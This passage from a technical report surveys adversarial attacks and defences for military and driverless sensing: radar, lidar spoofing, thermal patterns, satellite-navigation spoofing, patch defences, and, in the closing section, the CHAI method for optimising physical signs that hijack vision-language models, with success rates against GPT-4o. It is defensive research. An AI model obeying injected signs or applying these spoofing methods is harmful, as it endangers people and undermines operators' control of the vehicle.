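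These figures come from adding calculated reflections to MSTAR images. The calculation leaves out echoes that bounce between a reflector and the hull, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector from the radar's view. The attacker would also need to know the radar's technical specifications. A reflector at a calculated position might obstruct a sight or a moving part, and the crew would have to realign the reflectors after the vehicle moved. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system.

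Even a successful attack of this kind would not hide the vehicle, because the recognition model only classifies a target on which the image is already centred. A tank labelled as a lorry might drop down a target list, but the reflectors add bright points to the image that could draw attention to it.

Armies use reflectors against radar without any such calculation. In the summer of 2022, Britain's defence ministry reported that Russian forces had placed pyramid-shaped reflectors in the river beside the damaged Antonivka bridge near Kherson, probably to hide the bridge from radar imaging and missiles. As with the tyres on Russian bombers, the purpose is inferred and no test results are public.

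### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time the echo takes to return. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds came from 30 metres away. The lidar scans in many directions to build a cloud of points, and a detection algorithm then identifies cars, people and obstacles in it. Driverless ground vehicles often use lidar to find a path.

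A lidar receiver cannot easily distinguish the echo of its own laser from another laser's pulse. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 15 metres away, where there may be nothing. An attacker can add an object this way, but only by knowing when and in which direction the lidar fires. Removing an object is easier because the attacker can flood the receiver with pulses. The real echo still arrives, but the lidar uses one of the stronger false pulses and records the point at a meaningless distance.

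In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested spoofing attacks on nine lidars. They could insert a shape of their choice, such as a car or a person, into the data of only one, the VLP-16. Almost all previous research had used this early model, so the earlier papers had made the attack look more general than it was.

Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, originally to avoid interference from other lidars, and this also disrupts the false shapes an attacker adds. If the firing time varies unpredictably over a range of 100 nanoseconds, a false wall breaks up into points scattered over 15 metres of depth. Randomised timing does little against flooding, which doesn't require the attacker to match the lidar's timing, and Sato and colleagues could still hide objects from newer lidars.

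Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in pairs with a varying time gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. An attacker can match the gap by chance by flooding the lidar with pulses. Firing at a higher rate produces more matches but overheats the attacker's laser. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, avoided overheating by firing only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so the laser could cool between scans.

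They tested both kinds of flooding on a private road. A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. The table gives results at 60 km/h, from four runs with each lidar. The "no attack" columns show how often the detector missed the pedestrian when there was no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: missed, no attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128 (fingerprinting): missed, no attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
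|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Livox Horizon result is strong because the detector almost always missed the pedestrian until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the distance it needs to brake from that speed. The Hesai AT128 result is convincing beyond 50 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector did no worse under attack than without one, so the 50% success rate there is no evidence that the attack had an effect.

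In a separate test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware.ai crashed into a mock car that the attack had removed from its point cloud. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a more secure lidar chip, treats adaptive flooding as still effective against defences that use timing fingerprints. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, found that the raw signal, which most lidars discard, still contains traces of the real echo. Their software used the raw signal to recover 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests.

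False points can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots estimate their movement by matching each lidar scan to the previous one or to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacks three common programs that do this. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to surroundings of any shape, but the attacker must know the lidar's scanning pattern. According to the paper, random pulse timing should limit the attack.

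An attacker using a laser against a lidar needs a clear line of sight and must keep the beam on a small moving sensor. In the road trial, an infrared camera located the lidar from over 100 metres away by the light it emits. In a separate indoor test, with the lidar and camera both stationary, a detector using an ordinary camera worked at 5 metres and failed at 10. Attackers can also use mirrors instead of a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses them to redirect the lidar's own pulses, which can make a real object disappear or a false one appear. All of this work concerns civilian vehicles, and the road results do not establish how well the attacks would work against a military robot in dust and scrub.

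### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. Vehicles with warm engines and people stand out at night, which is why many military drones carry one. The camera does not measure temperature directly. To a rough approximation, the radiation reaching it from a surface is

L = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴,

where T is the surface's temperature in kelvin, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings that it reflects, and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε says how readily the surface radiates, from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect emitter. Take a panel at 300 K (27 °C) that reflects a cold sky at 260 K. With an emissivity of 0.9, it appears to be at about 297 K. With an emissivity of 0.5, it appears to be at about 282 K, although its real temperature is the same. An attacker can therefore draw a pattern with heat, insulation or a change of surface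 material.

The best-known experiments with thermal cameras involve people. *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a board of small light bulbs whose heat formed a pattern meant to fool the detector. In recorded video, the board lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 34.5%, compared with 14.9% for a blank board of the same size. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested clothes with a pattern of insulating aerogel. These lowered average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern of the same kind and 22.8% for fully insulated clothing. Most outdoor trials of vehicle patches lacked such controls.

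The comparison with fully insulated clothing also shows how these patterns differ from ordinary thermal camouflage. A thermal net reduces the contrast between a vehicle and its background, so that neither a person nor a detector notices the vehicle. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank with a heater, adds a false target and leaves the real one visible. An adversarial pattern, like a printed patch, deceives only the detector, and a person can still recognise the shape.

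Heat is a poor medium for adversarial patterns because it spreads between neighbouring areas, and a pattern that stands out at midnight may vanish when the sun warms the surface or the engine starts. Thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so from above they lose fine patterns at lower heights. There is far less evidence on thermal attacks than on visible-light ones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception, only one of which used infrared datasets. Success against YOLOv3 at ground level is weak evidence that an attack would work on a modern detector looking down on a tank.

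### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. For satellite i at a known position sᵢ, the receiver measures

ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + cb,

where x is the receiver's position and b is the error of its clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a signal's arrival time changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

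Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive so weak that a jammer on the ground can easily overpower them. A jammed receiver usually gives no position, whereas one that accepts a spoofer's signals, with their altered arrival times, calculates a precise but wrong position. Civilian signals follow a public format, and most carry no proof of origin. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but noise can still overpower them.

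Suppose a spoofer makes one of the five scout drones calculate its position as 500 metres east of where it really is. Its camera correctly detects the enemy vehicle 300 metres to the north, and the drone adds this offset to its own position, so the vehicle's reported position is also 500 metres too far east. The detector and planner can both work correctly and still produce a route to the wrong place. If the same false signals shift all five drones' calculated positions by the same amount, their reports agree, so merging them does not reveal the error.

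*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 demonstration at the White Sands test range in New Mexico. The team sent false GPS signals to a hovering helicopter drone. Its software calculated that it was rising and made it descend, until a safety pilot took over. Taking smooth control of a moving drone is harder, because the attacker has to know its position and motion fairly accurately.

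Ukraine provides the most evidence from war. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the US Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the hit rate was 6%. Patt did not publish the underlying data, but other reports also describe guided weapons losing accuracy there.

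Ukraine uses the same methods against Russian attack drones. After a raid by 188 drones in November 2024, its air force said that about half had disappeared from tracking, probably because of electronic warfare, and that a few had flown towards Belarus. Spoofing could explain the detours. The number that disappeared is harder to interpret because Russia also sends cheap decoys, some of which may run out of fuel. Russia has responded with antennas that combine several elements to suppress signals from the direction of a jammer.

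Evidence from elsewhere comes largely from civilian devices, whose false positions are publicly visible. During the war in Gaza, phones in Israel showed their location as Beirut airport. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly a thousand ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Persian Gulf. These cases prove that large-scale interference happens. They are weaker evidence of how often a spoofer can lead a particular military drone to a chosen place, which is much harder than making the drone lose its position.

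### Navigating by camera

When satellite navigation is unreliable, a drone can navigate by camera instead. Jamming of the radio link to the pilot gives designers another reason to use this method, since a drone that steers itself needs no link for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the think tank CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are field estimates rather than results from a controlled comparison, but they explain the demand for autonomous navigation.

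Drones commonly use cameras for guidance in three ways. In visual odometry, software compares successive images to estimate how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, and an error of 1% of the distance flown puts the drone 200 metres off after 20 km. In map matching, software compares the ground below with stored satellite images, which corrects the drift but works badly over snow, water or freshly shelled ground. In terminal guidance, an operator selects a target on the screen and a tracker keeps the drone pointed at it.

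*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on the downward-facing camera that some small drones use to hold still. Moving light projected onto the ground made the drone's software register a drift that was not happening, and the drone moved to correct it. *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that places an adversarial pattern in the scene. The pattern increased the error in the drone's estimated path in simulated flights, and the paper reports a comparable weakness in real footage.

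Both attacks need the pattern or light to fill a useful part of the image. That is feasible below a hovering drone or near a target, but very hard along a 20 km route at a height of several hundred metres. Terminal guidance seems more vulnerable because the attacker knows the camera will point at the vehicle the drone is about to hit. There is still little evidence for this. Of the three attacks on single-object trackers that Li and colleagues list, two altered the images digitally, and the third, designed as a physical attack, used a driving simulator.

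### Attacks on several sensors

Most military vehicles and many drones combine sensors, so an attacker who fools only one may achieve nothing. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks from the sensor to the accident. According to the paper, removing an object from a lidar's point cloud leads to a collision only if the software gives lidar the most weight, the attack continues with little interruption, and the hidden object is close.

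The weight of each sensor usually depends on its expected error. A simple way to combine position estimates xᵢ is

x̂ = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is the error that the software expects from sensor i. Suppose that a spoofer shifts the satellite position by 50 metres. If the software expects errors of 3 metres from both satellite navigation and the camera, the combined position moves by 25 metres. Over a featureless field, the expected error of the camera might rise to 30 metres, and then the combined position moves by 49.5 metres. The software could reject sensors that disagree by too much, but with a camera this uncertain, a gap of 50 metres is not unusual enough to trigger a strict alarm.

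*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied an attack that spoofed only the satellite signal of a self-driving system that combined satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. The attacker watched for periods when the other sensors were uncertain, then quickly increased the false shift in the satellite position. On recorded drives, this pushed the system's estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. The attacker had to follow the car closely and measure its position throughout.

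A single object can also deceive two sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, altered the shape of ordinary road objects, such as a traffic cone, so that neither the camera's nor the lidar's detector would find them. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time in their tests, and they also showed that a 3D-printed version could work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physical attack has to work despite changes in viewing angle, distance, lighting and motion, and an attack on two sensors has to do so for both at once.

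Whether fooling one sensor is enough also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attack makes a camera miss a vehicle 70% of the time and a thermal camera miss it 60% of the time, independently. If the software reports a vehicle when either camera detects it, the vehicle goes unreported in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. If the software requires both detections, the vehicle goes unreported in 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of cases. Requiring both protects better against decoys, however, because a decoy then has to fool both cameras. Mirror attacks exploit the uncertainty about which rule to apply. When the lidar detects an obstacle that the camera does not, the software has to decide whether the obstacle is false or the camera has missed something real, and either mistake can be dangerous when the vehicle is moving at speed.

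## Defences for sensing

A defender can train a model to withstand attacks, blank out suspicious parts of an image before the model analyses it, or check the model's answer against other evidence. Researchers have tested the first two mostly on classifiers, which give a whole image one label, but a scout drone needs a detector, which locates and labels individual objects in an image.

### Training on attacked images

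The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns and teach it the correct answer for each attacked image. Training then solves

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, and E for the average over training images x with correct answers y. The maximum inside the brackets is the standard evasion attack, with the same change δ, loss L and limit ε as before. The minimum outside the brackets is ordinary training on the attacked images.

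As the weights change, old attacks stop working, so the program has to compute new ones in every round. If finding an attack takes ten gradient steps, each update of the weights takes about eleven times as much computation as in normal training. The search is only approximate, so a model can do well against the attacks used in training and still fail against those found by a better search.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench measures robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each image collection.

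| Image collection | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The best defended ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies more than a third of attacked images, although the attack changes no pixel by more than 1.6% of the full scale. Even on images no enemy has altered, it is 12 points less accurate than an undefended model, but part of that gap exists because the two models have different designs. Compared with undefended models of the same design, defended ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later ones may do better.

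These figures also assume that the enemy uses the kind of attack the model was trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models with attacks based on other measures of the size of a change, and robust accuracy fell by an average of 23.5 points in the worst case. The most damaging attacks limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, which allows large changes to a few pixels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training helped models cope with changes in structure but not in colour.

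Another approach, purification, uses a generative model to redraw the image before the classifier analyses it. According to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), purification works better against unfamiliar attacks. But accuracy dropped sharply when the generative model was trained on a different image collection, which is a concern for an army that cannot collect images of the next battlefield in advance.

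*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to protect detectors against printed patterns. The method places patches at random positions on about half of the objects in the training images, keeping only the parts of each patch where the gradient is largest, and adds a faint change to the whole image. In tests on pictures of people, an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector had an average precision of 37.3% against a patch, while one trained with this method had 77.6%. Against two clothing patterns that cover most of the body, the training raised average precision from below 1% to 60.2% and 56.4%. On unaltered pictures, average precision fell from 96.2% to 95.4%.

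Without the faint change, a detector trained with patches reached only 35.4% against the test patch, no better than the undefended one. Results also varied by detector. DN-DETR, a newer design, reached 56.8% against one clothing pattern but only 16.8% against the other. The tests with printable patterns all involved people, so they are weak evidence about vehicles seen from above.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a different design, RobustDet, which estimates whether an image is adversarial and then adjusts the detector's weights accordingly. RobustDet outperformed two adversarially trained detectors on both attacked and ordinary images. However, this estimate gives attackers a new target, because an attacked image that passes as ordinary gets the wrong weights.

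### A guarantee against small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that every attack within a stated limit will fail, which adversarial training lacks. The best-known example for large models is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provides the method's standard guarantee.

The program makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each one. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model labels every copy, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. From these votes the program estimates pA, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB, the probability that it gets the runner-up. Since the votes are only a sample, it uses a cautious lower bound for pA and an upper bound for pB. The answer then stays the same for every change to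 the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how many votes can switch.

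With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16. Changing five colour values by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, almost reaches this radius. Five values are fewer than two pixels, since each pixel has three. A printed patch that fills 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a change of 0.5 × √1,200 ≈ 17.3, about fifteen times the radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the patch, although the patch may still fail. Adding more noise would increase σ, but it would also obscure the vehicle.

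Smoothing is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method needs up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and over 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. Using fewer copies shrinks the radius. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 matching labels, the radius is 1.91. The model also has to train on noisy images. Otherwise, certified accuracy drops sharply, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows.

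*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a model's output can change with its input. Its guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. Li and colleagues think certified methods for detectors still work only against very small changes to the input and take too long to run.

A certified answer can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from the University of Melbourne and Australia's defence science agency, point out that a model can certify its label for an image that an enemy has already altered. If that label is wrong, the certificate guarantees that small changes to the image won't correct it. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, which is useless but always earns a certificate.

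### Finding and masking a patch

A patch covers only one area of an image, so the defender can try to find that area and blank it out. Some programs look for unusually busy texture, some are trained on examples of patches, and some use a generative model to find areas that don't resemble ordinary images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences against adversarial patches on eleven detectors, using 94 types of patch and pictures of people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.7%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5% and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD did almost as well at 76.1%, but needed about 30 seconds per image, which rules it out for live video.

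NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but more attacks succeeded against it than against NutNet. In tests with printed patches photographed from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD performed worse than several other defences because it sometimes mistook people for patches and blanked them out. The same mistake on a drone would hide a vehicle in unusual camouflage, even if the vehicle carried no adversarial pattern.

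Natural-looking patches were harder to remove, and most defences improved average precision only slightly against two patches made to resemble ordinary pictures. But those two patches also had less effect on undefended detectors, whose average precision was 71% and 73%, compared with 34% to 44% for three patches that were more garish. An attacker who wants a patch to avoid both the filter and a human observer seems to give up much of its effect on the detector.

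### Masking with a guarantee

Certified masking defences such as PatchCleanser (2022) try masks all over the image, so they do not need to find the patch. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They used 36 overlapping square masks, placed so that at least one would completely cover a patch of up to 2.4% of the image, wherever it lay.

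The program first applies each mask to the image in turn and labels the result. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. If some differ from the majority, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, adds every possible second mask in turn, and labels the image again. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the program returns it. If none does, it returns the majority label.

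Suppose the model labels the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask covers it completely, and the model gives the correct label with that mask and any second one. No wrong label can persist under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label. Therefore, no patch within the limit can change the final answer. Checking this condition takes 666 model runs per image, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

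With an ordinary classifier, the method certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs, because a mask over the centre hides the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80. Training on masked images raised the share to 53.5% to 60.0%. The same problem could arise with military vehicles that differ only in a turret or a launcher.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only a single round of masks, so the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Its guarantee assumes one rectangular patch of known size.

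PatchCleanser's certificate comes from a clean image, but no one can be sure that an image from a drone in use is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that earlier masking methods of this kind can never certify an image on which a patch has already changed the model's prediction. Its method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these images. It reached 35.1% on ImageNet with patches 16 pixels wide.

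*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) protects object detectors from adversarial patches. It divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines, hides one side of each line at a time, and runs the detector on what remains. A patch that lies entirely on one side of a line is therefore hidden in one of the runs. The program then merges the boxes from all the runs. The defence lowered average precision on clean images by only about one point, but its default setting needs at least 60 extra detector runs per image.

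The guarantee depends heavily on where the patch is. When the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object, Xiang and colleagues could certify 35% to 68% of objects, depending on the detector and image collection. They could certify only 12% to 23% when the patch was on the object itself, such as on a vehicle's roof. Even for certified objects, the guaranteed box need only overlap the object slightly, which would be enough to alert an analyst but not to give an accurate position.

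### Attacks redesigned to beat the defence

Many defences have looked strong only because the attacker did not know about them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that defensive distillation, which trains a model on another model's confidence scores, cut one attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%. Distillation worked because it shrank the gradients that the attack relied on by a factor of 10³⁰. The weak points remained, and later attacks found them by computing the gradient differently.

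In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Patch defences have the same problem. The figures below show the average precision of Faster R-CNN in detecting people. The first column comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used patches designed against undefended detectors. The other two come from Li and colleagues, who redesigned each attack to beat the defence.

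| Defence | Patches that ignore the defence | Adaptive patch | Adaptive clothing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| PBCAT | not tested | 77.6% | 60.2% |

The two studies used different pictures and patches, so small differences between the columns mean little. But LGS, which smooths areas of busy texture, went from second best to worse than no defence. An attacker can beat it by making the patch smoother. Jedi held up better, perhaps because it looks for dense, unpredictable detail, which an attacker can't remove without weakening the patch. The last column is harder to interpret because the pattern covers most of the person, so even a perfect patch finder would blank out the person along with the clothing.

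In a separate adaptive test, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD remained largely effective. They attribute this to its large, complex model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and they say another defence resisted attack because it uses randomness. Neither explanation is very reassuring, because Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that relied on randomness or on gradients being hard to compute.

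A convincing evaluation therefore attacks the detector and its defence as a single system and gives the attacker full knowledge of both. It needs several kinds of attack because, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes, models can overfit to the ones used in training. Testers can also check for a hidden gradient. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, and an attacker allowed to change every pixel without limit should succeed every time. If either check fails, the attack is probably too weak. The results should include average precision on clean images, false alarms and the time per image, since a drone cannot rely on a defence that runs too slowly.

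### Checking against other evidence

The military system can also check a detection against data from other sensors, earlier frames and what is physically possible. These checks suit drones because they collect a stream of data from several instruments, whereas most of the experiments above used single pictures.

If a printed pattern hides a vehicle from the ordinary camera but not from the thermal one, the agent can move closer or alert a person instead of relying on one sensor and ignoring the other.

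Software can check detections across frames because a vehicle seen in one frame should still be nearby in the next. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 80% of frames, independently in each frame. Software that reports a vehicle after one detection in ten frames finds it 89% of the time, but software that requires three detections finds it only 32% of the time. The stricter rule reduces false alarms. If the detector makes a false detection in 2% of empty frames, again independently, false alarms occur in 18% of ten-frame sequences under the one-detection rule and in fewer than 0.1% under the three-detection rule. A better approach is to use the strict rule for new vehicles and a looser one for vehicles the drone is already tracking.

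Limits on motion can expose crude spoofing, but a patient attacker can stay within them. If a satellite receiver's position jumps 500 metres in one second, the drone would have to be flying at 1,800 km/h, and its accelerometers would have registered the change. Slower spoofing is harder to detect because accelerometers also drift. If they have an undetected constant error of 0.01 m/s², the position calculated from them drifts by ½ × 0.01 × t², which is half a metre after 10 seconds, 50 metres after 100 seconds and about 500 metres after 316 seconds. A spoofer who shifts the satellite position along the same curve produces a disagreement that looks like this ordinary sensor error. The drone ends up 500 metres from its calculated position in just over five minutes without a suspicious jump.

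An attacker can satisfy all the consistency checks by staying within the tolerance of each one, or by giving every sensor the same false evidence. An inflatable tank with a heater and metal reflectors resembles a real tank in camera, thermal and radar data. It also passes checks on movement between frames, because it stays still like a parked tank. If a vehicle is hidden before the drone arrives, there is no earlier detection to compare with. The checks also fail when apparently separate sources depend on the same signal, as when one spoofer shifts all five drones by the same distance. Consistency checks make an attack harder and more expensive, but they cannot distinguish a false scene from a true one if both produce the same measurements.

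### DARPA's GARD programme

The largest US military effort on these defences was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). DARPA launched it because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). One team, led by Intel with the Georgia Institute of Technology, received a four-year project on "coherence techniques" (Intel, 2020), which look for contradictions within an image or between video frames.

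GARD's most visible results are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a testbed called Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset called APRICOT and a set of simple defences for researchers to practise attacking. Armory runs the same defence against many attacks and scenarios so that others can repeat the result. APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real surroundings. The toolbox began outside the programme, and DARPA (2021) said GARD was developing it into a standard. GARD's manager said the aim was to help teams "avoid common mistakes that detract from their defense's robustness" (DARPA announcement, quoted in ExecutiveGov, 2021).

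In 2024 DARPA's Matt Turek said that the GARD programme had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). GARD was due to wind down that year. Its public summary gives no figures for how well the defences work and names no general solution. The tools do not show how military systems perform in the field, where the risks "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page.

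## Written signs that vision-language models obey

A plain object detector chooses labels from a fixed list and treats words painted on a roof as texture. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so an operator can ask it which of two roofs is safer to land on, or whether a car matches a description. It learned to read from training on vast numbers of images with text, so an enemy can put words where the model will read them.

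In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and another layer converts these into the same form as the vectors that represent words. The language model then processes the image and the operator's request together. Nothing in this combined input reliably distinguishes the operator's order from words on a wall. Liu and colleagues distinguish this kind of prompt injection from attacks on sensors. The camera works and the model reads the text correctly, but it wrongly treats the text as an instruction.

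Text can mislead a model without giving it an order. For example, a false name on the side of a vehicle can lead the model to identify the wrong vehicle, and a safeguard that checks only for commands would miss it.

### How CHAI designs a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", presents a method for finding signs that a model will obey. The US Air Force's research office partly funded the work. In this black-box attack, the attacker can't access the vehicle but can send test images to the same model. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the standing instructions that its designers gave the model. Knowledge of those instructions is a strong assumption for a military system, though an enemy might recover them from a crashed drone.

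The attacker collects photographs of the kind of scene that the vehicle will encounter and solves

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ].

Here π is a choice of wording and colours for the sign, g(Iᵢ, π) is photograph Iᵢ with that sign added, p is the text that the vehicle gives the model f, and yᵢ is the answer that the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of photographs on which the sign works.

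The search has two stages because there are far too many possible phrases to test. In the first stage, a second language model generates a short phrase. A program adds the phrase to the photographs in plain, high-contrast lettering, queries the target model and returns the score to the second model, which generates another phrase. The loop repeats until the attacker has a list of about ten phrases.

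The second stage chooses a phrase and its colours together. For the landing task, ten phrases and free choice of letter and background colour give 10 × 256⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, combinations. The program tests a random sample, keeps the combinations that work best, and draws the next sample mostly from those near them. After several rounds, the samples cluster around signs that work well.

Scoring each sign on many photographs makes it less dependent on one view. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate landing sign for each photograph, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 84% of the time on those photographs but only 48% on new ones. With one sign shared across all the photographs, the rates were 73% on those photographs and 71% on new ones.

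### What the signs achieved

The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with public weights, on three tasks in simulated or edited images. In the landing task, a drone chose between an empty roof and a crowded one with the sign on it. In the driving task, the sign was meant to change a car's action, for example by making it drive on while pedestrians crossed. In the tracking task, a drone searched for a police car, and text on an ordinary car was meant to make the model accept that car as the target. For a fourth test, the team printed signs and photographed them from a small robotic vehicle whose path another robot blocked.

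The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, with and without the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
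| Real vehicle, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

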